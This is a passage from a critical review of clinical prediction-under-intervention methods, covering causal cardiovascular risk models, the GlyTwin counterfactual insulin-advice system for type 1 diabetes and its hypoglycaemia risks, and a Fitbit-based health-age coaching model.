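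*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) searched the health literature up to the end of 2019 and found 13 relevant papers. Most of them estimated causal effects from observational data. The other approach was to add effects from elsewhere, such as clinical trials, to a prediction model.

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches on the PREDICT data, which by then covered 453,451 people. The researchers also tried just changing the model's inputs, a practice they believe is widespread in healthcare. For example, a doctor might change a patient's status from smoker to ex-smoker on the screen to show him how much he would gain by quitting.

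To estimate effects from the data, they used weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people with their recorded characteristics. This makes the treated and untreated groups comparable on those characteristics. The results below are relative risks, where 0.73 means an action cuts risk by 27% and anything above 1 means it raises risk. For the two kinds of drug, the first column shows the effect of changing only the medication input.

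| Action | Changing the inputs | Weighting | Published effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Starting blood pressure tablets | 1.41 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Starting cholesterol-lowering drugs | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Blood pressure tablets appear to raise risk by 41% when only the model's medication input changes. When Lin and colleagues also lowered the blood pressure input to 130, to reflect the tablets' intended effect, the model still gave a 12% increase. Weighting gave a 16% increase, which they consider implausible and almost certainly due to confounding by something unrecorded. Its confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1.62, so the estimate is compatible with the trial result but also with serious harm.

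Changing the model's inputs worked fairly well for smoking and for lowering cholesterol without drugs, if the published effects are right. But nothing in the model distinguishes these answers from the wrong one about tablets. Lin and colleagues recommend checking such answers against trials before relying on them, though anyone who has a suitable trial result could use it directly instead of the model's answer.

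### Three models and a patient called Jane

This is the approach that Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, develop. They start with an existing method that fixes the treatment's effect at a causal estimate, usually from trials, and fits the rest of the model around it:

$$\log(\text{hazard}) = \text{baseline} + \beta_X X + \beta_A^{\text{causal}} A.$$

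The hazard is the rate of events among people who have not yet had one. Because $\beta_A^{\text{causal}}$ is fixed, confounding in the records cannot reverse the treatment's apparent effect.

Their example is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, a systolic pressure of 140 and a BMI of 30. An ordinary model puts her ten-year cardiovascular risk at 15.3% without blood pressure tablets and 17.7% with them, the same reversal as in PREDICT. With the tablets' effect fixed, her estimated risk is 17.3% without them and 12.8% with them.

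A trial's estimate of the tablets' effect already includes the benefit of lower blood pressure, which is a mediator. If the doctor enters a patient's new, lower reading after treatment starts, the model counts that benefit twice, once through the tablets and once through the pressure. After three months, Jane's pressure falls to 120 and her estimated risk on tablets drops from 12.8% to 11.1%, although the first estimate already assumed that the tablets would lower her pressure. Her estimated risk without tablets also falls, from 17.3% to 15.0%, because the model assumes that her pressure would stay at 120 if she stopped. The apparent benefit of continuing therefore shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 3.9, which could discourage a patient who is unsure whether to keep taking the tablets.

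The first of the three proposed models, the Unexposed Mediator Model, avoids this by using the blood pressure the patient would have without treatment. In practice this is the last reading before treatment began, so the doctor still enters 140. Jane's risk is then 13.0% with tablets and 17.5% without them at both visits. The method assumes her untreated pressure would not have changed with age. It also requires a reading from before treatment, which was missing for more than a third of the people already taking tablets.

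It becomes unwieldy when there are many possible actions, and most medical records do not include changes in diet or exercise anyway. The Modifiable Risk Factor Model therefore represents every action by what it does to blood pressure, BMI and non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus HDL). Sperrin and colleagues took the effects of these risk factors from published reviews. Each additional mmHg of systolic pressure multiplies the hazard by 1.025, for example, so a fall of 20 multiplies it by

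$$1.025^{-20} \approx 0.61.$$

This lowers Jane's risk from 18.7% to 12.0%. The model assigns no further benefit to lowering blood pressure below 120, BMI below 25 or non-HDL cholesterol below 2.6. These floors would remove any reason for a counterfactual search to recommend a BMI of 15, which Lenatti's limits allowed.

Fixing so many effects made the predictions less accurate. The Two-Component Model deals with this by using an ordinary prediction for the patient's risk at the first visit and applying causal effects only to later changes:

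$$\log(\text{hazard}) = b(X_0) + \beta_{\text{causal}}(m_k - m_0).$$

Here $b(X_0)$ is the ordinary prediction, $m_0$ contains the risk factors at the first visit, and $m_k$ contains their values at visit $k$ or under a proposed action. Confounding can still affect $b$, but it matters less because $b$ only describes the patient's present risk. The doctor needs the first-visit values for every calculation, which could be a problem if the patient changes practice and the old records are lost.

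This model puts Jane's current risk at 16.9%. Tablets that brought her blood pressure to 120 would lower her risk to 10.7%, and statins would lower it to 12.6%. If drugs, diet and exercise together brought all three risk factors to healthy levels, her risk would be 6.2%.

### Results on four million patients

Sperrin and colleagues used the British primary care records of 2 million women and 2 million men, developing the models on half and evaluating them on the other half. Their main measure of calibration, the average gap between predicted and observed ten-year risk, was 0.5 percentage points for the Modifiable Risk Factor Model and 0.1 percentage points for the Two-Component Model.

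Half a point matters here because the median age was about 35, and most people that young have a very low risk. A tenth of the people had errors of at least 1.4 points with the Modifiable Risk Factor Model, compared with at least 0.2 points with the Two-Component Model, so the Two-Component Model is a worthwhile improvement.

Both figures measure how well the models predict risk if patients continue their current treatment, not whether Jane's risk would fall to 10.7% on tablets. Many patients started or stopped drugs during the study, so the researchers had to calculate when events would have happened without those changes, using the same treatment effects they had put into the models. An error in those effects could easily go unnoticed. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with larger and smaller effects, calibration across the whole population barely changed.

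They also tried a check that did not rely on the imported effects. It drops patients from the analysis when they depart from the treatment being assessed and gives more weight to similar patients who remain. By this method, the Two-Component Model's predictions were consistently off in the same direction. But very few patients had most of the weight, and treatment effects estimated under the same assumptions came out reversed. The check was probably confounded too, so it is weak evidence against the model, but the predictions people would act on still have no convincing independent support.

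### Diet and exercise

The models also require a correct causal diagram, in which every route from an action to cardiovascular disease passes through one of the three risk factors or appears as a separate direct effect. Exercise might protect the heart in ways that do not show up in blood pressure, weight or cholesterol, and the model would omit those benefits unless someone added them. The effects must also combine without interacting and apply to the patients who use the calculator as well as to the people in the original trials.

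Sperrin and colleagues also assume that a given change in a risk factor brings the same benefit however the patient achieves that change. They acknowledge that this assumption needs investigation. Without it, they would have to estimate separately how every diet and exercise plan affects cardiovascular disease, and reliable estimates are not generally available.

Lin and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their published effect for lowering blood pressure without drugs, 0.65, comes from people whose pressure fell by 10 mmHg on medication. They note that evidence on lifestyle changes is lacking and that diet and exercise probably have different effects. The figure may be a reasonable guess, but a patient who saw it in a calculator would probably assume it came from studies of people who changed their habits.

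Even when the effects are available, it is easy to make mistakes when combining them. According to Sperrin and colleagues, a diet that lowered Jane's BMI by 5 would also lower her non-HDL cholesterol by 0.522 mmol/L and her systolic pressure by 3.5 mmHg. They calculate that her risk would then be 15.2%. But their published hazard ratios give about 12.8% if all three changes are included and 15.3% if only the BMI change is, so the published figure seems to omit most of the diet's benefit. Jane might reasonably decide that losing about a sixth of her weight was not worth a 1.7 percentage point reduction in risk, when the reduction under the model's assumptions is about 4 points.

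"Doing nothing" is also not clearly defined. Records show whether a patient started a statin, so a model can estimate the risk of someone who never does, but they rarely show changes such as starting to walk to work. The estimated risk "without lifestyle changes" therefore includes the effects of whatever changes people happened to make.

The same research group has been developing CHARIOT, a calculator for patients. According to CPRD's *CHARIOT cardiovascular health assessment and risk based intervention optimisation*, a summary from the database that supplied the records, many people do not understand their risk score or find the lifestyle advice too impersonal. CHARIOT is meant to answer questions such as "what if I lost 2 stone?" The group planned to estimate the effects of drugs from patient records, but to take the effects of lifestyle changes mainly from trials and other outside sources.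 The University of Manchester's *CHARIOT* project page describes the tool as part of the health record that patients can see. Sperrin and colleagues cite a 2025 companion paper on CHARIOT's development and internal validation (testing it on data from the same source).

Another tool, the CVRM eCoach, combines a prediction under intervention with goal setting, monitoring and cards to help people choose what to change. In the study protocol by van Mierlo (2025), the inputs include diet and physical activity as well as the usual risk factors.

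Such tools still need trials, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some groups of clinicians access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. This would show whether using the model improves health, but not whether its individual predictions are right, because patients and doctors would still choose the treatments. To test the predictions, researchers would need trials that randomly assign the treatments themselves. Many such trials exist for statins and blood pressure tablets, but far fewer for the diets and exercise plans that a patient might enter into a calculator.

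## Insulin and meal suggestions for type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. A pump gives them a slow background supply (basal insulin) and larger doses (boluses), mostly at meals. The right bolus depends on how much carbohydrate the person is about to eat, their current glucose, and how much insulin from earlier doses is still acting. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages nerves, kidneys and blood vessels over the years. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia within hours, so bad advice about insulin can do harm much sooner than bad advice from a heart-risk calculator.

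GlyTwin is a program that takes a meal likely to send glucose above 180 mg/dL and searches for a small change that would prevent this, such as two more units of insulin. Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues propose it in *GlyTwin* (2025) as a source of advice for patients and their carers. Their first version, from April 2025, used data from 21 people, and a later revision used data from 50. The results below are from the revision unless stated otherwise.

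### 50 pump users and 2,672 meals

The 50 participants were patients at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. For about 26 days each, they wore a sensor that measured glucose every five minutes and a pump running Control-IQ. This software adjusts basal insulin automatically, suspends it when it predicts low glucose, and adds correction boluses when glucose is high. The participants' average HbA1c was 6.7%, slightly better than the usual target of about 7%. The researchers collected data from 100 people but had to exclude half, partly because some took quick boluses without entering their carbohydrate. GlyTwin's results therefore come from people who were already counting carbohydrate and controlling their glucose fairly well.

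The researchers extracted 2,672 meals, of which 1,220 led to high glucose. They trained a small neural network on 2,328 meals from 43 people to predict from 11 inputs whether a meal would lead to high glucose, and tested it on 344 meals from the other seven people. It classified about 83% of the test meals correctly, including 92% of those with a normal outcome but only 70% of those with a high one. Patients relying on its predictions would therefore get no suggestion for almost a third of the meals that needed one. The 83% may also be slightly too high, since the researchers seem to have used the same seven people's data to choose the network's design.

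GlyTwin uses the same network for every patient and personalizes only the search limits and preference weights, although Arefeen and colleagues call it a digital twin.

### How the search finds a change

GlyTwin can change four of the 11 inputs: grams of carbohydrate, units of bolus insulin, the time between the bolus and the meal, and glucose before the meal. It works as follows:

1. Change each input in turn by one step, which is 5 grams, 0.5 units, 5 minutes or 10 mg/dL.
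2. Calculate how much each step alters $f$, the network's predicted probability of normal glucose. This gives a sensitivity score for each input,

$$S_i = \frac{f(x + \delta_i) - f(x)}{\delta_i},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the step size. The method then rescales the scores to lie between -1 and 1.

3. Add two preference weights between 0 and 1, one from the physician ($w_p$) and one from the patient ($w_u$):

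$$C_i = |S_i| + w_{p,i} + w_{u,i}.$$

4. Move the input with the highest $C_i$ by one step in the direction that makes normal glucose more likely. If this takes it past its limit, hold it at the limit and leave it out of later rounds.
5. Repeat until the predicted probability of normal glucose reaches 0.6, the search stops making progress, or 400 rounds have passed.

Each person has their own limits on carbohydrate, insulin and timing, but glucose before the meal must be between 100 and 170 mg/dL for everyone. GlyTwin found a counterfactual for every meal in the test, taking about five seconds and changing 2.6 inputs on average.

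With a threshold of 0.6, the network can still predict up to a 40% chance of high glucose after the change. Arefeen and colleagues chose this threshold as a compromise. At 0.75, more of the suggestions passed a check by a second model, but the changes were larger. Lenatti's diabetes targets involved the same trade-off.

The preference weights are supposed to make the advice fit the patient. In the main comparison with other methods, every weight was 1, so the weights did not affect which input changed. For a separate test, the researchers chose weights for an imaginary physician and assigned the patient's weights at random, without asking any patients what they would prefer. The combined weights were 0.1 for carbohydrate, 1.9 for insulin, 1.9 for timing and 0.7 for glucose before the meal.

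Inputs with larger weights changed more ($r^2 = 0.71$), but this follows almost automatically from the formula. Sensitivity can add at most 1 to the score, so carbohydrate could not score above 1.1 or glucose above 1.7. Insulin and timing would score at least 1.9, so they would always come first until they reached their limits.

Patients' real preferences could also cause problems. If a patient says she would rather not change what she eats, the search is more likely to suggest extra insulin. Her preference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that a larger dose is safe for her.

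### Three tests of validity

Arefeen and colleagues checked the suggestions with three tests that did not use the original network, and compared GlyTwin with several existing programs. DiCE, which Lenatti also used for comparison, came close:

| Share of suggestions predicted to work | GlyTwin | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Second statistical model | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Seven most similar recorded meals | 87.3% | 83.1% |
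| Physiological simulator | 90% | 86.2% |

The second model is a set of decision trees that was correct for about 80% of real meals. It can catch suggestions that work only because of a quirk in the neural network. But both models learned from the same records, so if those records misrepresent insulin's effects, both may learn the same error. Arefeen and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models does not prove the suggestions would work in the body.

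The second test finds the seven recorded meals most like the suggested one and takes a majority vote on their outcomes. The result, 87.3%, means that similar meals were usually not followed by high glucose. The researchers describe it in their summary as effectiveness in preventing high glucose, but no participant had followed a suggestion. The people who ate the similar meals may have differed in ways that the inputs do not capture, such as how active they had been that day.

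The physiological simulator, LoopInsighT1, is the most informative of the three. It uses equations for how carbohydrate enters the blood and how the body absorbs and responds to insulin, so extra insulin lowers simulated glucose whatever patterns the pump records contain. A suggestion passed if simulated glucose stayed within the target range, normally 70 to 180 mg/dL, so this test could in principle catch hypoglycaemia as well as high glucose. About one suggestion in ten failed, but Arefeen and colleagues do not report how many failed because glucose fell too low.

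The simulator also has to match the individual patient. In the one example given in full, the inputs include the patient's age and ethnicity but not her weight or insulin sensitivity, which largely determine how far a dose lowers glucose. A dose that keeps an average virtual patient's glucose in range could be too much for someone more sensitive to insulin.

The overall figures also hide a large difference between individuals. Validity measured by the second model was only 0.481 (13 of 27 meals) for ages 40 to 47. Arefeen and colleagues suggest that this group's physiology was more variable, but the meals may all have come from one person. The group's average age is exactly 40, and the breakdown by HbA1c includes a group with the same validity, the same number of meals and an average HbA1c of 6.3%. *AZT1D*, an earlier description of the dataset by Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues (2025),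 lists 25 participants, including one man aged 40 with an HbA1c of 6.3%.

All 27 meals therefore probably came from him. If so, validity was about 96% for the other six people in the test and 48% for him. In the first version, Arefeen and colleagues reported 100% validity for ages 37 to 46 and 25% for ages 47 to 56, which is another reason to doubt that age explains the difference. The method may instead work badly for some individuals, which would be more worrying, and seven people are too few to estimate how many.

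### Low glucose is not an outcome

The network predicts either high or normal glucose and has no outcome for low glucose. The outcome appears to depend on the highest reading in the two hours after the bolus, so a meal after which glucose peaked at 150 and later fell to 55 would count as normal. The sensors recorded low readings, so leaving out a low-glucose outcome was a design choice.

As a result, the only safeguards against too large a dose are that the search stops once the network is confident enough and that it cannot exceed the patient's personal limit. GlyTwin also omits basic precautions in insulin dosing. Arefeen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for insulin still active from earlier doses, maximum bolus sizes or minimum intervals between boluses.

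One example of a counterfactual is to take two more units of insulin before a meal. An invented patient can show how this might go wrong. Suppose each unit eventually lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL and covers 10 grams of carbohydrate. Her glucose is 130 mg/dL. She eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and takes 6 units, which brings her back to 130 after four hours. In between, her glucose peaks at 195, so the meal counts as high. The insulin has had 40% of its effect by the peak, 65% by two hours and all of it by four hours.

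| | Glucose with 6 units | Glucose with 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meal | 130 | 130 |
| At the peak (75 minutes) | 195 | 163 |
| After two hours | 175 | 123 |
| After four hours | 130 | 50 |

With the two extra units, her glucose peaks well below 180 mg/dL and looks excellent after two hours. This would count as a success in GlyTwin. Two hours later, her glucose is 50 mg/dL, and she may be asleep if this was a late dinner.

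A better remedy would have been to take the same 6 units earlier, so that more of the insulin was working when the carbohydrate was absorbed. GlyTwin can suggest this too, and it moved the bolus earlier for 78 of the 130 test meals for which Arefeen and colleagues report the timing. But if a larger dose raises the predicted probability faster, nothing in the search favors the earlier dose on safety grounds.

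Insulin still active from an earlier dose makes the margin smaller. If one unit was still active when she started eating, she would end up at 90 without any change, and one extra unit would bring her down to 50. This is called insulin stacking, and Arefeen and colleagues report that it was very common in their data.

The pump would offer some protection by suspending basal insulin when it predicted a low, but it cannot take back a bolus, as Namazi and Shakeri (2026) point out in *From Prediction to Practice*. They also used data from four clinical trials to test how well forecasting models could warn of low glucose at least 15 minutes ahead. When set to allow about two false alarms a day, the models caught 68% of episodes in general, but only 50% of those that began within half an hour of a bolus. A patient who takes another dose while an earlier one is still working may therefore get less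 warning than usual.

Arefeen and colleagues' own examples raise similar concerns. In one, a 67-year-old called Rachel ate 41 grams of carbohydrate, took 4.1 units of insulin and had high glucose afterwards. In the first version, they write that she could have prevented this with 7.69 units, 88% more insulin, and a glucose of 100 before the meal instead of 113. If Rachel's sensitivity to insulin were the same as the invented patient's, these changes would leave her glucose about 157 mg/dL lower than it would otherwise have been. She would stay above 70 only if her glucose would otherwise have been at least 227 several hours after the meal. Arefeen and colleagues do not report what her glucose actually did.

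The extra 3.59 units are not a multiple of the half-unit step, so the search probably stopped at Rachel's personal limit. At one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, 7.69 units would suit a meal with 77 grams. She may well have taken that much without trouble for a larger meal than this one. GlyTwin scored 100% for plausibility because each value it suggested fell within the range seen in the data, but that does not show that the dose suits the meal.

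Another example in the first version is Tracey, a 41-year-old woman whose glucose before eating was 70 mg/dL and falling by about 3 mg/dL every five minutes. The suggestion was to take her insulin five minutes before the meal. Someone whose glucose is about to drop below 70 needs carbohydrate first. The revised version uses a different example under the same name.

### Waiting to eat and delaying insulin

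The new Tracey, who is 69, had still not eaten 45 minutes after taking insulin for a meal, and her glucose was 149 and rising slightly. GlyTwin suggested that she eat 10 grams less carbohydrate and wait for her glucose to fall before eating.

She can eat less, although 10 grams is a large share of a small meal. Waiting is more difficult, because glucose is a biomarker and GlyTwin does not estimate how long it would take to fall. She might be having dinner with her family or have only half an hour for lunch. She has also already taken insulin for food she has not eaten, so if she gets distracted while waiting, she could have a hypo before the meal.

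Waiting also lengthens the gap between bolus and meal. If she took her insulin at 6:00 and postpones eating from 6:45 until 7:00, the gap grows from 45 minutes to an hour. The search treats the gap and the glucose level as separate inputs, so it can lower one without changing the other. The inconsistent cholesterol targets for diabetes prevention had the same cause.

Another problem with the timing suggestions is that nobody recorded when the participants ate. Arefeen and colleagues assumed that each meal began 72 minutes before the highest glucose reading. They took this figure from a study in which the time to peak had a standard deviation of 23 minutes, and they note that sensor noise and the pump's adjustments can shift the peak further. Advice to move a bolus by five minutes is therefore much more precise than the data behind it.

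GlyTwin suggested taking the insulin five minutes later for 14 of the 130 meals and ten minutes later for another nine. The first version had often recommended taking insulin after the meal. These suggestions are surprising because the researchers cite late boluses as a major cause of high glucose after eating. A newer glucose model, described in *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026), also predicts a smaller rise when a person takes 3 units of insulin before a 40-gram meal than during or after it.

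Arefeen and colleagues say they have no firm explanation for the delay. They suspect that it helps to avoid insulin stacking, since these suggestions mostly came from meals at which people had taken several doses close together, and GlyTwin tended to recommend a single larger bolus instead. But the main danger of stacking is hypoglycaemia, which is not one of the network's outcomes, and active insulin is not one of its inputs. Preventing hypoglycaemia therefore cannot be why the search selected the delay. A link in the records between late insulin and good outcomes, whatever its cause, would be enough to produce the advice.

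They also built a version that can only move insulin earlier. It did equally well when judged by the second model and slightly worse on the other two tests, with 83.5% for similar meals and 86.9% in the simulator. That small drop seems acceptable if it removes advice that nobody can explain.

### The pump's own corrections

Control-IQ gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Extra insulin can therefore be associated with high glucose in its records, for much the same reason that blood pressure tablets are associated with heart attacks in PREDICT. A model trained on these records may underestimate how much insulin lowers glucose, or even learn that insulin raises it.

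Namazi and Shakeri tested this with simulated patients on Control-IQ. They trained forecasting models on ordinary simulated days, then changed the insulin while keeping the patient, meals and everything else the same. On the ordinary days, more insulin was associated with higher glucose later (a correlation of about 0.45), but when only the insulin changed, more of it lowered glucose.

Six of Namazi and Shakeri's models predicted the effect of changing basal insulin in the wrong direction more than 90% of the time. They did better with boluses, getting the direction right in 48% to 86% of cases, but this was not enough to choose good doses. The best model picked the best available bolus in 31% of cases, while always making the same change would have done so in 48%, although Namazi and Shakeri chose that change with hindsight, which gave it an advantage. They caution that their scoring may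 favour large doses because it stops after four hours and can miss low blood glucose later on.

They did not test GlyTwin. It changes bolus insulin but not basal insulin, and in Rachel's case at least, its network associated more insulin with better outcomes. But its bolus input counts all bolus insulin given from the start of the meal, or from the food bolus if that came first, until glucose peaks. This total can include corrections that the pump gave because glucose was already rising. The dataset labels automatic boluses separately, so the researchers could have excluded them.

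Mixing them in probably makes insulin look weaker than it is. That matters for safety because the search keeps adding insulin until the predicted probability reaches 0.6. If the network underestimates the effect of each half unit, the recommended dose will be too high. The patient also can't know the total when choosing a dose before the meal, because it depends on what the pump does afterwards.

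Other researchers are more cautious about similar results. In *SSMCGM-Stream*, the predicted response to insulin includes an initial rise in glucose. The paper warns against interpreting the response causally because only about a third of the correction doses were isolated from other events.

*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same laboratory as GlyTwin, does take low glucose into account. It recommends one action an hour: eat 5 to 50 grams of carbohydrate, inject 2 to 15 units of insulin, or do nothing. In training, it loses 7 points for each mg/dL of glucose below 70 and 2 for each mg/dL above 180. In simulated days for 25 people, the best version kept glucose in range 85% of the time, and glucose was below 70 only 0.5% of the time.

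These results depend on another model, trained on pump records, that predicted how glucose would respond, and there is some reason to doubt its predictions. When the researchers ran a policy that chose actions at random for comparison, simulated glucose was below 70 only 5.9% of the time. If that policy chose evenly among the three kinds of action and the permitted doses, it would have injected about 68 units of insulin a day at arbitrary times. Even with random snacks, a real person would probably have spent far more time with low glucose, so the simulation may greatly underestimate insulin's effect. The simulation also assumed that patients followed every recommendation exactly.

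### Plans for testing in people

Arefeen and colleagues respond to safety concerns partly by citing their design, which used feedback from clinicians and set limits for each person. They describe the resulting suggestions as clinically reasonable and consistent with current guidelines. The limits rule out some extreme advice, but as Rachel's example suggests, a limit on the dose alone can allow far too much insulin for a small meal. A limit that accounted for carbohydrate and active insulin would be more useful, and the team plans to add active insulin to a later version.

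They also stress that GlyTwin is a proof of concept and that nobody has tested its suggestions clinically. They propose to do so in three phases:

1. Endocrinologists and nurse practitioners try it on recorded data and judge whether the suggestions are correct and useful.
2. A small group of patients follows its suggestions under an endocrinologist's supervision, with close monitoring of glucose after meals.
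3. A larger group uses it in a mobile app, and researchers compare this period with an earlier one without it.

Starting with clinicians and old data is sensible because a bad suggestion can't hurt anyone at that stage. But the plan mentions only the predicted risk of high glucose for the first phase and doesn't include a count of hypoglycaemic events until the third. Clinicians could run the recorded meals through a simulator for several hours and count the hypoglycaemic events before any patient takes an extra unit of insulin. The comparison in the third phase would also be easier to trust if the researchers randomly assigned patients to use the app or not, since people often manage their diabetes differently once they join a study.

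No trial of GlyTwin in people appears to have been published by December 2026, but researchers have tested other tools that simulate a person's glucose. *A digital twin-enhanced decision support system* (Builes-Montaño, Lema-Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of a simulation-assisted bolus calculator with 28 participants. The trial found a 7% improvement in time in range.

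In a six-month trial at the University of Virginia, 72 people with automated pumps could try out treatment decisions on a simulated version of themselves (UVA Center for Diabetes Technology, *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation*, 2026). Time in range rose from 72% to 77%, and average HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.6% (UVA Center for Diabetes Technology, *Digital Twin Technology*, 2025). These results are encouraging for simulation as an aid to dosing, but neither trial tested GlyTwin's method of changing a classifier's inputs until its prediction flips. Physicians have also reviewed AI-generated insulin advice in trials, and *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, concludes that human oversight is still essential.

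## A wearable coach that simulates the next twelve weeks

GlyTwin's advice covers one meal at a time, but getting fitter takes months. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Google Research, built a coaching system that simulates twelve weeks at a time from the data a Fitbit records. A formula converts the wearer's habits and pulse into a "health age". SensorWM, a model trained on 96,957 Fitbit users, then projects how the wearer's body would change if they walked, slept or exercised more. Finally, a language model turns the best projections into a written plan.

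The system ranks simulated futures by how much they lower health age for a given amount of effort, rather than looking for the smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction. Including effort is at least an attempt to account for whether the person could make the change.

### Turning habits into years

Coachable Health Age starts from the wearer's actual age and adds or subtracts years for daily steps, nightly sleep, resting pulse and Active Zone Minutes. The last of these are minutes of exercise that raises the heart rate, with vigorous minutes counting double. For each input, the researchers took hazard ratios from published studies, which compare the rate of disease at one level of the input with the rate at a reference level. The formula is

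$$\text{health age} = \text{age} + \frac{1}{0.1}\sum_i w_i \log(\text{HR}_i).$$

The 0.1 comes from the assumption that the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. A habit that raises that risk by 10% therefore adds about one year, before weighting.

The weights $w_i$ are below 1 because the inputs overlap. People who walk a lot also tend to have more active minutes, so giving both full weight would count the same exercise twice. The researchers calculated the weights from the correlations between the four inputs in an earlier study called WEAR-ME, without using data on who later fell ill.

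Their example is a 29-year-old with these habits:

| Input | Value | Hazard ratio | Weight | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 9,000 | 0.88 | 0.48 | -0.61 |
| Active minutes per week | 420 | 0.71 | 0.70 | -2.39 |
| Resting pulse | 60 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Hours of sleep | 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Total | | | | -3.00 |

This gives a health age of 26. Without the weights, it would be about 24.3.

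Walking more than 9,000 steps a day does not lower health age further, nor does exceeding 500 active minutes a week or having a pulse below 60. All sleep between 6 and 9 hours counts the same. These limits prevent anyone from reaching a very low health age by overdoing one habit, and the four inputs together can subtract at most 3.3 years. An optional input has a much larger effect, adding 6.9 years if a separate model classes the wearer as insulin resistant.

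The hazard ratios come from studies of different illnesses: diabetes for steps, heart failure for pulse, and cardiovascular disease for sleep and active minutes. Their weighted sum is not the hazard of any one disease, so researchers need to test what it means on people whose later health is known.

### How much disease goes with a health-age year

Lee and colleagues tested the measure on 14,663 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. None had hypertension, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start, and 1,402 were later diagnosed with at least one. The measure is designed so that each additional year of health age corresponds to about a 10% higher hazard. After adjustment for age, sex and BMI, the observed increase was only about 2%, or 4% in a second analysis that updated health age every three months. The upper confidence limits were 4% and 5%, so chance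 is unlikely to explain the gap.

If the scale worked as designed, the 29-year-old's three years would mean a 26% lower hazard. At 2% to 4% a year, they would mean a hazard 6% to 11% lower. Each year of *actual* age also went with only 2% to 3% more disease in these models, so "three years younger" may still fairly describe how the person compares with others, but it would be a mistake to read it as a 26% lower risk of disease.

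Adjusting for BMI may account for part of the gap in two ways. Heavier people tend to walk less and have a faster pulse, and their weight also makes diabetes and hypertension more likely. To that extent BMI is a confounder, and adjusting for it rightly removes an association that doesn't reflect a benefit of walking more. But inactivity can also cause weight gain, which makes BMI partly a mediator, so adjusting for it also removes some of the real benefit of being active from the estimate. Lee and colleagues report only disease models that include BMI, so we can't tell from their results how much either effect matters.

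Another likely reason is that none of the hazard ratios came from studies of hypertension, although it was among the diagnoses for 1,125 of the 1,402 people. A third is that the researchers used each day's lowest heart rate as a substitute for resting pulse. It averaged 55, and the formula ignores differences below 60, so pulse could have contributed little for most participants.

Adding health age to a model based on age, sex and BMI improved its predictions only slightly. The C-index, roughly the share of pairs of people in which a model gives the higher risk to the person who falls ill first, rose from 0.649 to 0.654. The improvement was about twice as large in people under 50, whose ages vary less and are therefore less useful for prediction.

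Health age also changes a good deal without coaching. The researchers tracked 1,464 Fitbit users for two years, and health age improved by at least a year in 549 of them and worsened by at least a year in 511. A one-year drop after starting a plan is therefore not enough to show that the plan worked.

### Projecting the body forward

SensorWM divides each week's data into actions and states. The actions are steps, sleep and minutes of cardio exercise. The states include resting pulse, heart rate variability, breathing rate and time in deep sleep. An encoder condenses the states for week $t$ into 128 numbers, $z_t$, and the model predicts the next week from the last two:

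$$z_{t+1} = z_t + F(z_t, a_t)(z_t - z_{t-1}).$$

Here $a_t$ is the week's actions. The model calculates the change over the next week by applying a matrix $F$, which depends on the person's condition and behaviour, to the change over the last week. It repeats this step for twelve weeks, and a decoder converts the results back into a pulse and other measurements.

In a simplified version with pulse alone, suppose a man's pulse was 71 the week before last and 70 last week, and $F$ is 0.8 if he keeps his present habits and 0.9 if he exercises more. After twelve weeks, his projected pulse is 66.3 with his present habits and 63.5 with more exercise. But if his pulse had risen from 69 to 70, the same multipliers would give 73.7 and 76.5, and exercise would seem to make him worse.

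The real $F$ is a 128 by 128 matrix that can change the direction of a movement, so it need not make this mistake. But it needs some movement to act on. If two weeks' states were exactly the same, the projection would be flat whatever the person did. Real weeks are never identical, but the projected response to exercise still depends on how much the body happened to change in the previous fortnight. Someone getting over a fever, for example, would start with a large change that had little to do with their fitness.

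The researchers tested SensorWM on people whose data it had not seen in training. They gave it two weeks of each person's measurements, plus the person's actual steps, sleep and cardio minutes for the weeks to be forecast. It predicted resting pulse with an $R^2$ of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.70 for assuming that pulse stayed the same. It did better than all the simpler methods on 15 of 20 measurements. These are good forecasts, although assuming no change ignores how active the person was during the forecast weeks. But a coach would need to predict the effect of deliberately changing someone's habits, which these forecasts do not do.

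Lee and colleagues describe the projections as associations rather than guaranteed causal effects, because diet, medication, illness and stress can also affect the measurements. People recovering from flu, for example, walk more each week while their pulse comes down. A model trained on many such weeks may overestimate how much walking lowers the pulse. The same kind of confounding made blood pressure tablets look harmful in PREDICT, but here it would exaggerate a benefit.

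### Advice that is coherent over time

In December 2025, Chukwu and colleagues argued that a counterfactual for clinical advice should describe a sustained course of action and carry forward the effects of each change. SensorWM largely works this way. A change in one week's steps affects the projected pulse for the next week, which affects the week after.

The system treats steps, sleep and cardio exercise as separate settings, so an extra hour of exercise does not leave less time for sleep. The simulations also seem to apply the full change from the first week, whereas the written plan builds up to it in three four-week phases. A user who reached the target in week nine would have kept it up for only four weeks by the end, but the plan would still show the benefit projected for twelve.

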